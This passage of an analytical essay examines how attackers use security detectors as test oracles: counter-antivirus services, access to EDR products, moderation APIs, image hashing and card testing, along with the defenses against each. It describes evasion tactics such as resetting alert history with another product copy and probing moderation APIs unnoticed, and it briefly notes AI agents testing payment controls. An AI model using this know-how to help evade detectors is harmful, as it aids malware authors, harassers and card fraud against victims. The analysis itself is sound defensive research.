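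The seizure's effect on the supply of private testing is harder to determine. Scan4You stopped in 2016, and nine years later AVCheck was among the largest services of its kind, so removing one prominent provider did not end the demand. A replacement for AVCheck would not be surprising. Other services targeted by Operation Endgame have returned after a takedown. In June 2026, police and their partners had to take two information-stealing malware services, Amadey and StealC, offline for a second time, according to the Netherlands Police's *Operation Endgame*.

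The seizure may have done more lasting damage to customers' trust. Anyone who signs up for a new counter-antivirus service now has to consider that its administrators may be careless with the customer list, or that the police may control the login page. These risks would matter most to the established groups that the police most want to catch, because those groups have the most to lose from being identified. Measuring the effect would require figures on how much testing criminals did before and after May 2025, which only the criminals and perhaps the investigators have.

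### The trade in access to EDR products

Counter-antivirus services mostly test whether scanners will flag a file. Many organisations now also rely on endpoint detection and response (EDR), security software that monitors each computer, reports to a central console and can block suspicious activity. An attacker who wants to know how a target's EDR will respond has a reason to obtain the same product.

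In April 2025, SentinelOne, an American company that makes an EDR product, described in *Top Tier Target* how criminals try to do this. The company is writing about its own product and benefits if readers find the threat serious and its response impressive. But security companies don't usually like to admit that criminals obtain their software, and SentinelOne can see attempts on its own systems that outsiders can't. Its account is more useful as evidence of the kinds of abuse that occur than of how common they are.

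Criminals look for two kinds of access to security products. One is access to a victim's console, where the organisation's security staff manage the product. An intruder there may be able to switch protection off or suppress alerts. The other is a working copy of the program that runs on each computer. If nobody is monitoring that copy, an attacker can use it to test how well malware works against the product. Only this second use makes the product a test oracle, but sellers offer both kinds in the same places.

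SentinelOne describes a mature market on long-established cybercrime forums, where people openly buy, sell and rent access to security products. Part of the trade has moved to private messaging apps, and bots on Telegram automate some of the sales. Sellers often get their access from stolen passwords. Malware collects long lists of login details from infected computers, including some that belong to customers of security companies.

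Some groups try to bribe employees instead. SentinelOne has seen offers of more than $20,000 to staff at targeted companies for inside help. That is over 100,000 times the price of a scan on Scan4You. The offers indicate how much some groups can spend on getting past a company's defences, but they don't measure what an EDR verdict is worth, because an insider can help with much more than testing.

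The closest successor to the counter-antivirus services is what SentinelOne calls "EDR Testing-as-a-Service". A seller runs the EDR products and gives customers a semi-private place to test and refine malware against them with less risk of exposure, though customers may not get a full console or their own copy of the program. SentinelOne believes this dramatically improves an attacker's chances, but it offers no measurements, and the one example it reproduces is a forum post proposing such a service. These services evidently appeal to criminals, but it isn't clear how many operate or how well they work.

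There is better evidence that ransomware groups test against EDR products in some way. Leaked material from the ransomware group Black Basta includes discussion of pre-attack tests against products from several companies, such as SentinelOne, CrowdStrike, Carbon Black and Palo Alto Networks. Unlike advertisements, which show only what sellers hope to sell, the leak shows what a working criminal group did. SentinelOne concluded that the group was evaluating security products systematically. Testing several products makes sense for a group that attacks many organisations, because it can't know which product the next victim will have.

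### Nitrogen and the resellers

The ransomware group Nitrogen bought EDR products without going through other criminals. According to SentinelOne, the group posed as real companies, using lookalike websites and email addresses, and ordered official licences in their names. SentinelOne believes that a well-funded Russian national runs Nitrogen and has ties to two older ransomware groups, Maze and Snatch.

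Nitrogen usually approached small resellers, which sell licences on behalf of security companies. Many of these resellers do little to check who a buyer is, and the group kept its contact with them brief. It obtained genuine licences this way, often more cheaply and with less risk than on the criminal market.

In the Scan4You case, Bondars's customers had to trust a criminal with their malware and payment details, and the police could arrest him. A group that buys its own licence needs no such middleman, so the police have no shared customer database to seize. But the group has to buy from a legitimate business, which can ask questions before selling, so the defender's best opportunity comes earlier, at the point of sale.

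### How a security company can respond

SentinelOne describes defences before and after a sale. Before a sale, its security researchers share what they know about criminal groups with the staff who deal with resellers and customers, so those staff can notice an unusual licence request or a change in a reseller's orders. SentinelOne also checks requests automatically, for example for a mismatch between the company a buyer claims to represent and the buyer's internet domain. The system can flag a risky request for human review and sometimes block it.

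After a sale, SentinelOne looks for unusual use of the console and of the tokens that connect each installed copy to a customer's account. It revokes any leaked access it finds. Copies that depended on that access are then cut off from the wider platform, and the company calls them orphans. A criminal may still have the software on a computer but can do less with it.

Revoking access can't take back what an attacker has already learned. Someone who needed only a few tests may have finished before the company noticed, as the retail hackers finished with Scan4You after four submissions. Checks on buyers avoid this problem, but they can delay honest customers. A young company with a new domain and little public history may resemble an impostor, and SentinelOne gives no false-positive rate for its checks.

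It also gives no figures for how many leaked copies it has revoked or how many suspicious buyers it has turned away. The same report does give figures for North Korean workers who apply for jobs at the company under false identities. The company had tracked about 360 personas and more than 1,000 applications. Similar figures for licences would help other companies judge whether checking buyers is worth the effort.

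### What repeated tests did to a live product

An attacker with a working EDR product still has to deal with what the product does during the tests. Some evidence on this comes from a lab study that was not trying to use the product as an oracle. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) compares AI agents that adjust a company's defences. Prinos and Brush work for Horizon3.ai, which sells NodeZero, an automated tool for penetration tests, which are authorised attacks meant to find weaknesses. They ran NodeZero repeatedly against a small network of their own, with eight computers protected by Microsoft's EDR product, Defender XDR.

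Each attack took about one to two hours. In the early trials, the researchers did not clear the alerts between attacks, so they built up until Defender rated the computers as high-risk. Its automated response system, which Microsoft sets to full automation by default, then began to interrupt the attacks by restricting user accounts, cutting computers off from the network and stopping NodeZero's actions before they could produce useful data. As a result, several runs in a row returned almost nothing.

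This spoiled the researchers' measurements, so they added a stage after every experiment to close the alerts and return the lab to its starting state. They still had to lift some of the restrictions on user accounts by hand.

The same behaviour would make the product's verdicts harder to interpret for someone using it to test malware. The first section modelled a detector as f(x), which assumes that the verdict depends only on the item x. In this lab the outcome also depended on the history of earlier alerts, h, so f(x, h) would be a better description. If a test fails, the attacker can't easily tell whether the product recognised the new draft or was still reacting to previous ones. In the extreme case, if Defender stops all activity on a computer it has already flagged as suspicious, the result is the same for every x and the attacker learns nothing about the draft.

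When VirusTotal's engines detect a file, they don't become more likely to flag the same user's next one. A live EDR product can, which makes it a worse oracle than a scanner in this respect, even though it more closely matches what the victim runs. Its reactions can also be hard to explain. Prinos and Brush found that Defender's automatic behaviour changed during their evaluation, and even as the product's administrators they could not see how it reached individual decisions.

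The automatic response matters because human analysts could easily miss the alerts from a few failed tests. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study by Yang and colleagues of alerts at security operations centres, the teams that monitor organisations' networks. Analysts there faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and only 0.01% of them came from real attacks, which is two or three a day at the lower figure. Software that keeps a running total for each computer has a better chance of noticing the failed tests.

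The lab result does not show that EDR products can protect themselves. It concerns one product in one small network, and Prinos and Brush mention it as a practical difficulty without reporting how many runs it took. NodeZero was also attacking the whole network, which presumably sets off far more alerts than trying a single file. Most importantly, alerts can build up only if the product raises them. In another study that the paper cites, Karantzas and Patsakis tested eleven EDR products against four realistic attack scenarios, and most of the products neither blocked nor recorded the majority of the attacks.

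The history is also tied to particular computers and accounts. A tester with another copy of the product may be able to start again with a clean record, much as Facebook's attackers got around per-account limits by opening more accounts. How much repeated testing counts against an attacker therefore depends partly on how hard it is to buy, rent or steal another copy, which depends in part on the resellers that Nitrogen exploited.

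## Content-moderation APIs

Content-moderation APIs check text and images for hate, threats, sexual material and other harms, so that even a small website can screen what its users post. Harassers and propagandists who want their messages to stay online have a reason to probe these services. A developer account can be enough to test a message, whereas an attacker who wants to test malware against an EDR product has to buy, rent or steal a copy of it.

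### What the services return

OpenAI's moderation endpoint accepts text and images. According to OpenAI's *Moderation*, each response contains an overall flag and, for each of 13 categories, a flag and a score between 0 and 1. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the model flags only the violence category. A score is the model's confidence that the content belongs in the category, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean worse content.

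Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety rates severity instead. *Harm categories* describes four main kinds of harmful content: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The service rates text from 0 to 7 in each category, depending on how serious the consequences of showing it would be. Customers can choose a shorter scale of 0, 2, 4 and 6, the only one available for images.

Perspective API, made by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, mainly scores comments for toxicity. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Perspective can also score comments as insults, threats or identity attacks. The sample comment in Google's *Get started with Perspective API* scores 0.9 out of 1.0 for toxicity. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) explains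 that Jigsaw scaled the scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. A score of 0.9 is therefore not the probability that a comment on an ordinary forum is toxic.

All three services return more information than a verdict alone. Azure's response to a text can take 8⁴ = 4,096 values and so carry up to 12 bits, or 8 bits on the shorter scale. OpenAI's 13 category flags could carry up to 13 bits even without the scores. The real figures must be much lower, because most messages are harmless in most categories and the categories overlap. An attacker who uses these services still counts as score-based in NIST's terms.

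### How a platform turns a score into a decision

The platform using the API, not the company providing it, decides what happens to a message. In the simplest case, the platform chooses a threshold t and acts on a message x if the API's score s(x) is at least t. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also more harmless ones. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* gives the example of games, where a developer might set a lower threshold for children than for adults. Two platforms can therefore use the same API and treat the same message differently.

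Many platforms also use human moderators. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five moderation APIs, describes several arrangements. Moderators can make every decision with the score as guidance, or software can handle the clear cases and send moderators only the messages near the threshold. A site with few resources may automatically delete everything above the threshold. Instead of deleting a post, platforms can also hold it temporarily, restrict it by age or country, attach a warning, or stop recommending it.

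All three providers advise against leaving moderation decisions to software alone. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. Microsoft wants human reviewers to catch mistakes and help people whose content the system wrongly flagged. Jigsaw's *A Guide to Help You Get Started with Perspective API* recommends using the service to support human moderators, "never to replace them".

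Some websites show the score to the person writing the comment. AI Business' *Jigsaw says its AI-based comment moderation service now processes 500m requests* reports that Vox Media's comment platform, Coral, used Perspective to tell people in real time how toxic their comments seemed. In a controlled study with the newspaper publisher McClatchy, 40% of commenters changed their messages to make them less toxic. These websites deliberately offered an oracle, hoping people would make rude comments more polite, but the same feedback would have helped someone who only wanted a lower score.

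### Calling the API and posting on the platform

An outsider can test content by calling the API directly or by posting it on a platform and checking whether it is removed. Calling the API is faster and more private, and it returns scores, but it doesn't reveal the platform's threshold or how its human moderators would judge the content. Posting tests the platform's whole system, but the result may come late and without a score. Other users may also report the post, and the platform may ban the account.

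Failed attempts are also much less likely to expose an attacker to a moderation API than to a platform. A platform can count repeated violations against an account, much as Microsoft's Defender counted earlier alerts against the computers in Prinos and Brush's lab. A moderation API has little reason to do so, because honest customers send it hateful messages all day to be checked. A long run of "harmful" verdicts is therefore not suspicious in itself.

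The caps on free use are also generous. OpenAI allows free accounts 250 requests a minute and 5,000 a day, ten times the daily quota on VirusTotal's older public API. OpenAI also limits them to 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a minute, so only short messages can be sent at the full rate.

An API's results are more useful to an attacker if the target uses the same detector. Small forums and news sites have often relied on Perspective, and The New York Times adopted it in 2017. According to an article republished by OODA Loop, YouTube and Facebook were already building their own classifiers by then. For someone trying to post on one of the largest platforms, a public API is therefore only a substitute for the platform's own detector, though it may be a good one if both were trained on similar data.

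In 2017, the year Perspective launched, researchers noticed that its public scores could help an abuser. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017), from the University of Washington, found that small changes to an abusive phrase could greatly lower its score while leaving it abusive.

### The evidence of hostile use

Public evidence that attackers use moderation APIs as test oracles is much weaker than the evidence that they use malware scanners this way. OpenAI's moderation guide, Microsoft's transparency note and Jigsaw's closure notice describe no case like the ones Dixon found on VirusTotal. However, companies would not normally report abuse in product documentation, and an attacker who made a few dozen calls would probably go unnoticed.

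A legitimate developer who generates text with a model, scores it, adjusts the model and tries again follows the same steps as an attacker. But the developer wants the text to be less harmful, while the attacker only wants it to look that way. Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) reports that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used Perspective to evaluate the toxicity of their models' output and to reduce harmful training data. In their survey of research on Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues found 61 papers that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data.

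Around 2021, Jigsaw's engineers noticed that requests sometimes spiked, according to OODA Loop. But a spike shows only that someone is sending many queries. A company testing a chatbot before release could cause one, and a careful attacker would not need to send that many queries.

Hostile use of moderation APIs by AI agents is hard to measure because it resembles legitimate use. Software has generated text and sent it to these APIs for years, so an agent that did the same would not stand out. Providers could look for accounts that keep submitting versions of the same abusive message until one passes, but a developer testing how well the detector catches reworded abuse would produce a similar record.

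### What an independent audit found

The best argument for keeping these APIs open is that outsiders can discover errors that the providers have missed or not published. For example, Hartmann and colleagues audited services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw by sending them more than five million queries between March and August 2024. They could see only the services' answers, as an attacker would.

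They ran three experiments. The first compared the services' answers with human labels on four collections of text, overall and for eight groups that are often targets of hate speech. In the second, they changed only the word for a majority group to one for a minority, such as "straight" to "gay", so a higher score meant that the detector was reacting to the name of the group. The third took texts the services had misjudged and estimated how much each word contributed to the error. It needed over a million queries, which took two weeks of continuous requests for Perspective and Microsoft's service.

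The table gives the error rates on two of the collections. Civil Comments contains longer comments with mostly explicit abuse. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on stereotypes and implied hate.

| Service | Harmless texts flagged, Civil Comments | Hateful texts missed, Civil Comments | Harmless texts flagged, SBIC | Hateful texts missed, SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
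| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Every service missed a larger share of the hateful texts in SBIC. Google's missed the fewest in both collections, but only because it flagged so much. In one test, it flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. All five services relied heavily on words that name a group. Replacing a majority term with "gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The services also often flagged people arguing against hate speech or using a reclaimed slur about themselves.

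The result for Perspective shows most clearly why the auditors had to be independent. Jigsaw had reported an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 on its own test data. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The audit found an AUC of 0.97 on Civil Comments, a dataset Jigsaw had published, but only 0.74 on SBIC, which includes implied hate. A forum that relied on Jigsaw's figure would have had no reason to expect such a large drop.

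Error rates on a real forum would differ from these percentages. About half of each collection was hateful, many examples were chosen for their difficulty, and people disagree about what counts as hate speech. The study also covered only English. But it tested all the services on the same texts, so its comparison is fairer than one based on the companies' own tests.

Three of the audit's five results are for detectors that customers have replaced or soon will, so the tests need to be repeated. OpenAI released its current moderation model in September 2024, a month after the experiments ended. The study tested Microsoft's older Azure Content Moderator, and Microsoft recommends in its *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions* that customers move to the newer product. Perspective is about to close.

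The companies' own documents don't fill the gap. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports how well the current model's scores separate harmful from harmless text, on a measure where 1 is perfect. The results range from 0.64 for threatening harassment to 0.95 for sexual content. The evaluation used only datasets available in September 2024. The document gives no false-positive rates for the flags that many customers will act on, but an outsider with access to the API could measure those rates.

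### What auditors need, and what attackers can use

Auditors need far more queries than an attacker who only wants to get one message through. The four collections in the audit contain 104,800 texts. Checking each once on OpenAI's current free tier would take 21 days, and the experiments on individual words would take much longer. A strict daily cap would therefore stop an audit long before it stopped someone like the retail hackers on Scan4You, who needed only four submissions. Fees have a similar effect, and Hartmann and colleagues warn that many researchers and civil society organisations cannot afford large audits.

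Auditors also need to know which version of a detector they are testing. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing version numbers. In a study that Hartmann and colleagues describe, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version of the service. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. A ranking of 37 language models also changed. Researchers who compared results from different years may have been measuring changes in Perspective rather than in what they were studying.

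Unannounced changes to a moderation model make an attacker's earlier results less reliable. OpenAI says it plans to upgrade its moderation model continuously, but the only dated version it lists is from September 2024, so results collected two years ago may still be correct. This stability helps customers keep a consistent threshold and researchers reproduce results, but it also lets attackers reuse what they have learned. A provider could publish the date of each update without keeping the old version available. Auditors would then know when to repeat their tests, while attackers would learn only that their earlier results might be out of date.

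Perspective will close to all users after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests in February and is not helping customers move to another product. It attributes the closure to advances in AI, less demand for a separate tool of this kind and its own changing mission, and doesn't mention abuse of the API.

At its peak, Perspective processed 500 million requests a day, and researchers depended on it heavily. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it, and have released its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets so that others can continue to study the detector. The release will be of limited use to attackers because no platform runs the detector.

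Many customers will probably replace Perspective with general-purpose language models. In the support thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, users of the Discourse forum software discussed doing this. Each forum could then give a model its own instructions, so an attacker would no longer have one public detector that matched many targets. The forums may still share weaknesses if they use the same few models. But auditors too would have to test each forum's setup separately, and few forums would offer an API for this.

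### PhotoDNA and PDQ

Microsoft and Meta have made opposite choices about who can use their tools for recognising known harmful images. Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ both turn an image into a short code, called a hash, that stays nearly the same if someone resizes the image or saves it in another format. A platform compares the hash of each new upload with a list of hashes from images that investigators have already identified, such as pictures of child sexual abuse. Microsoft offers PhotoDNA only to organisations it has vetted, while anyone can use PDQ because Meta published its source code in 2019.

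Vetting lets Microsoft know who its users are and makes it harder for an abuser to experiment, but small platforms must wait for approval and outside researchers can't easily check how often the tool makes mistakes. Platforms can install PDQ immediately and researchers can test it, but an abuser can also install and test it on a private computer, where no defender sees the queries.

Publishing PDQ is less risky than publishing a whole classifier. Anyone with a classifier's code and trained parameters can get a verdict on any message, whereas PDQ only computes an image's hash, and the verdict also depends on the list of hashes it is compared with. The organisations that hold these lists can keep them private even when the software is public, so someone with only the software can't learn from it whether a platform would recognise a particular image.

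OpenAI's general moderation endpoint is free and open to developers, but OpenAI provides its classifier for child sexual abuse images only to approved organisations and tells everyone else not to send suspected images to the general model. This seems reasonable. Many websites need to check for insults, and mistakes there are usually tolerable. Far fewer organisations have a legitimate reason to test images of child abuse, and an abuser who learned how to get them past the classifier could do much more harm.

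### The duty to give reasons

A provider can restrict its API or return less detail without wronging the people whose messages it checks. A platform that removes someone's post has less freedom to withhold detail, at least in the European Union. Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires companies that store users' content to give a user clear and specific reasons when they restrict that content because it is illegal or breaks their rules.

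According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the duty to give reasons applies when a platform deletes a post, blocks access to it, demotes it, withholds payments or suspends an account. It applies only if the platform has the user's electronic contact details, and the platform must provide the reasons by the date the restriction begins. The statement must identify the facts behind the decision, the law or rule applied, any use of automated tools, and how the user can appeal.

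These rights matter because moderation systems make many mistakes. On HateXplain, a collection of short and explicit posts, the services in the 2024 audit flagged between 41% and 77% of the harmless texts. A person whose post is removed without explanation may not know there is a decision to appeal.

But the reasons also let a tester know that a post was caught. A platform that secretly hid a public post, as Facebook once hid suspected phishers' messages, would now normally break Article 17. If a platform follows the law, a post that brings no notice has probably not been restricted. Previously, users couldn't infer this from the lack of a notice, which protected the detector.

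The law makes an exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", and its preamble mentions bots and fake accounts as ways of spreading it. The exception covers much ordinary spam, where withholding explanations is particularly useful to defenders. It doesn't obviously cover harassment, or political messages spread by a network of fake accounts, because they aren't commercial. If an AI agent ran such a network, the platform would apparently owe its operator an explanation for each removal.

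Under Article 17, a platform must name the rule a post broke, but it doesn't have to disclose the post's score or the threshold it crossed. It must explain a restriction when it imposes it, but it can leave a post up while it investigates the accounts behind it, then remove those accounts all at once. The operator then learns the result once, after a delay, instead of soon after each post, though other users remain exposed to the posts in the meantime.

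## Payment-fraud detectors and card testing

Criminals use payment systems to find out which stolen or guessed card details work, a practice the payments industry calls card testing. They can do this because payment systems answer every query, usually within about two seconds. The buyer needs to know whether to try another card, and the merchant needs to know whether to send the goods, so a payment system can't delay its answer in the way a platform can leave a post up while it investigates the account behind it.

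A malware tester learns how antivirus engines respond to a file, and an antivirus company can make that knowledge worthless by updating its engine. A card tester mainly learns whether a card number is good. Updating the fraud detector doesn't change that, so the bank has to cancel the card.

### From checkout to approval

*Does The Online Card Payment Landscape Unwittingly Facilitate Fraud?* (Ali, Arief and colleagues, 2017) describes the steps of an online payment. The customer types the card details into the merchant's payment page. The merchant sends them to a payment gateway, a company that handles payment requests for many merchants, and the gateway passes the request to a card network such as Visa or Mastercard. The network connects the gateway to the issuing bank, which holds the customer's account and approves or declines the payment. The money moves later, in a step called settlement.

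Each party sees a different part of the traffic:

| Party | What it can see | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | Attempts to pay in its own shop | Which card details to ask for and how many tries to allow |
| Payment gateway | Attempts at all the merchants it serves | Filters that catch repeated failures |
| Card network | Requests from many gateways to many banks | Warnings, risk scores and blocks across the network |
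| Issuing bank | The customer's balance, address and usual spending | The decision to approve or decline |

Any of these parties can assess the risk of fraud. In May 2024, Visa (2024) announced a score that estimates how likely a payment is to be part of a card-testing attack. The model can use up to 182 attributes of a payment and returns a two-digit score in 20 milliseconds. The issuing bank can use the score in its own rules for approving payments.

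A two-digit score has 100 possible values and could carry up to 6.6 bits, but it goes to the bank, and the shopper sees only the final answer. Payment systems therefore already hide the kind of detail that VirusTotal and the moderation APIs give to anyone who asks. This protects the detector better than it protects the cards, because someone testing whether a card works needs only a yes or no.

### What card testers do and what it costs

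Visa's guide for merchants, *Anti-Enumeration and Account Testing Best Practices for Merchants* (2023), distinguishes enumeration attacks from account testing. In an enumeration attack, a criminal submits many payments with guessed values to find valid card details. In account testing, a criminal makes one or two small payments to check that an account is active before using or selling it. Visa's later statistics generally use "enumeration" for card testing as a whole.

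Criminals have also paid for this service. Prosecutors allege that Denis Kulkov, who lives in Russia, created a website called Try2Check in 2005 and misused the systems of a large American payment processor to check cards. Bulk sellers of stolen cards used the site to show buyers what share of a batch still worked. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York reported at least 17 million checks in the 13 months from September 2021 and at least $18 million in bitcoin earnings over the life of the business (*Cybercriminal Network Fueling the Global Stolen Credit Card Trade is Dismantled*). American, German and Austrian authorities took the site offline in May 2023. Kulkov had not been tried when the office announced the charges.

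Try2Check charged 20 cents per card, according to The Record. Scan4You charged 15 cents for about 30 antivirus verdicts, or about half a cent each, so checking a card cost about 40 times as much as one verdict. The higher price makes sense if the buyer can sell the result. A card is worth more as soon as it passes a check, while a malware author still has to deploy the malware to make money from a clean scan.

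The checks also needed no AI, because a script can submit a card number and record the reply without anyone having to decide how to revise the number. An AI agent therefore adds less to basic card testing than to malware development, though it could help a criminal adapt when a merchant changes its defences. Visa (2026) reported in November that attackers use AI and agents to test payment controls, among other tasks. It found that AI mostly makes existing kinds of fraud faster, larger and more precise. Visa's announcement gives no estimate of how much card testing AI agents do.

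Visa put fraud losses from card testing at $1.1 billion in its 2023 financial year, and a third of the accounts that testers had identified suffered fraud within five days. In a spring 2025 threat report, Visa (2025) gave about the same annual loss and counted hundreds of millions of suspected attack transactions in six months, 22% more than in the previous six months.

Losses have since fallen, and in the second half of 2025 they were 16% lower than a year earlier, according to Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026). In the first half of 2026, losses fell by 21.4% from a year earlier, although the worldwide volume of attacks rose by 35%. If the two figures cover the same activity, losses per attack fell by about 42%. Visa attributes the improvement to its own blocking, which stopped three times as many card-testing transactions as in the previous six months.

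The fall in losses is encouraging but may be overstated. Visa can count only the attacks it recognises, so better detection alone would raise the recorded volume and lower the loss per attempt. Losses can also come long after the testing. For *Five Forces Reshaping Payment Security in 2025* (2025), Visa examined card data from two criminal shops and traced 85% to 93% of the exposed accounts to card-testing attacks at least 12 months earlier. Some cards tested in early 2026 may therefore not cause losses until 2027.

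### What the Newcastle study found

In the 2017 paper, Ali and three co-authors examined the payment pages of 389 of the world's most popular shopping websites, using only their own cards. Most sites limited how often someone could try to pay with incorrect details: 276 allowed between 6 and 10 attempts, while six set no limit. But each site counted only its own failures, so if nobody added up the attempts across sites, a tester could keep going by spreading them over hundreds of shops.

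A card tester can get around limits by using shops that already exist, whereas Facebook's attackers had to open new accounts. Ali and colleagues concluded that no merchant could prevent such an attack by improving its own security alone.

Mastercard's network detected the test after fewer than ten attempts, even when the researchers spread them over several websites. Visa's network did not detect it on any card, whichever bank had issued it, though the team tested only seven Visa cards. Mastercard's result showed that a network could count failed attempts across different shops, so the problem was not inherent in card payments.

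The 47 websites that used 3-D Secure were also protected. With this scheme, the issuing bank checks the cardholder's identity before authorising a payment, for instance by asking for a password. The bank can therefore see every request for a card, whichever merchant sends it. But merchants had a good reason to avoid 3-D Secure. The paper cites figures from the payments company Adyen that up to 43% of customers in the United States and 55% in China abandoned a purchase when the 3-D Secure screen appeared.

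Ali and colleagues told Visa and 36 of the affected websites about their findings. Four weeks later, eight of the 36 websites had changed their payment pages. One of them, among the ten most visited websites in the world, replaced unlimited attempts with a limit of 100 per card in 24 hours. Two others started asking for the customer's address, which the researchers thought might weaken the system as a whole by giving card testers another detail to check. Two more added CAPTCHAs but, after hearing more from the researchers, replaced them with limits on attempts from each IP address, which were less trouble for customers.

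### What Visa's network sees now

By April 2023, Visa said it monitored all clients of its network for card testing. Its fall 2025 threat report said that attackers spread their attempts thinly across merchants around the world, so the limits at each merchant often miss them. The Newcastle team had found this weakness eight years earlier. Merchants still can't see each other's failed attempts, but Visa can now connect them using machine-learning models that look for patterns across its whole network.

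A merchant that looks at one payment computes f(x), while the card network computes something closer to f(x, h), where h includes what has recently happened to the same card elsewhere. Microsoft's Defender also behaved more like f(x, h) in Prinos and Brush's lab. A tester might escape Defender's record of earlier alerts by using another copy of the product, but moving to another shop doesn't reset a card's history with its network.

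Network monitoring is also limited because each network has much less data about activity on other networks. A criminal who tries each card only once or twice leaves little history on any one card, so the network has to find something else that the attempts share, such as the device or the merchant. In its merchant guide, Visa asks shops to report the internet addresses, email addresses and customer names behind suspected tests so that it can link the tests.

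Visa warns in the same guide that criminals sometimes control the merchant account, either by opening one under a false identity or by taking over a real merchant's. A limit on the merchant's payment page is then useless because the criminal controls the page, but the payments are still visible to the network.

Most of the public evidence that Visa's monitoring works is Visa's own reports of falling losses. Visa has not published the share of attacks it detects. An independent repeat of the Newcastle test would show more directly whether Visa now catches what it missed in 2017, but nobody seems to have published one.

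### Stripe's jump from 59% to 97%

Stripe, which processes payments for other businesses, said in its 2025 announcement of a new AI model for payments that its older models had reduced card testing by 80% over two years. Stripe said the new model, which it trained on tens of billions of transactions, then raised the detection rate for attacks on large businesses by 64% almost overnight. The introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Stripe's Emily Sands, *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, gives the detection rates as 59% before and 97% after, which matches the relative increase of about 64%.

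Stripe had been missing 41 of every 100 attacks and now missed three, a reduction of about 93%. The model evaluates each payment together with recent activity by the same buyer, card, device and merchant, which is a form of query-pattern monitoring. A small payment that looks ordinary on its own may look suspicious when compared with the hundred before it.

Stripe sells this product, and the figures apply only to large businesses. A small shop has fewer payments to compare, so its gain may differ. Stripe must also know about the attacks its model missed to calculate a detection rate, and neither account describes how it found them. Neither account gives the number of cards an attacker had tested by the time the model detected an attack, which matters because an attacker who learns that 50 cards work before being blocked has still gained something.

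The most important missing figure is the false-positive rate. Visa said in 2024 that its score cut false positives by 85% compared with other risk models, but it didn't give the rates. Out of a million honest payments, an 85% reduction would leave 1,500 wrongly flagged if the older model's false-positive rate was 1%, but only 150 if it was 0.1%. A bank would want to know the actual rate before deciding whether to decline flagged payments automatically.

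Stripe tries to limit the harm to honest buyers by changing which defenses it uses as an attack develops. According to its *Protect yourself from card testing*, these defenses combine AI models with rate limits, CAPTCHAs and continuing reviews. A merchant can therefore keep its checkout simple most of the time and accept more inconvenience during an attack.

### Visa's limits for merchants

A merchant has less reason to stop card testing than the people who lose money from it. A tester may check a card at one shop and use it to buy something at another, so the first shop bears only part of the cost. This may help explain why 28 of the 36 websites in the Newcastle study changed nothing, though Ali and colleagues did not learn the reasons.

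Visa addresses this through the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program. An acquirer is the bank or payment company that accepts card payments on a merchant's behalf. The current version of the programme took effect in April 2025, when Visa merged five older fraud and dispute programmes and added criteria for card testing. Each month, Visa calculates

enumeration ratio = E / A,

where A is the number of payment requests for a merchant and E is the number of those that Visa identifies as card testing. Both include declined requests as well as approved ones. According to a fact sheet from Visa (2025), acquirers must take steps to keep merchants below a ratio of 20% and a count of 300,000 card-testing requests. The payment company Checkout.com explains in *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)* that a merchant has to exceed both limits to fall into the excessive category. Visa allowed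 a grace period until the end of September 2025 before it began to charge fees.

Counting declined requests is essential because the programme's main measure divides reported fraud and disputes by settled payments. A failed test never settles and nobody disputes it, so failed tests do not raise that ratio, however many a shop receives.

The limits are high. Consider a shop that normally receives 50,000 payment requests a month and gets another 250,000 from card testers. Its ratio is 83%, but its count of 250,000 is below the 300,000 limit, so the shop isn't in the excessive category. The programme puts pressure on the acquirers of the most heavily abused merchants and leaves most smaller cases to the merchants' own defences and Visa's network monitoring.

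### Why decline messages are vague

Merchants are often advised to tell a buyer only that a payment failed, not which detail was wrong. Naming the detail would help the buyer, but it would also help a card tester. Suppose a shop checks four details and names the one that was wrong. Including approval, the shop has five possible responses, which can carry up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, compared with one bit for a plain yes or no. More importantly, the tester also learns that some of the details were right.

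When a merchant asks a bank to verify a card without charging it, the bank's reply reports separately on the account, the security code and the address. The merchant can use these results to decide whether to accept the card, while showing the buyer only a general message.

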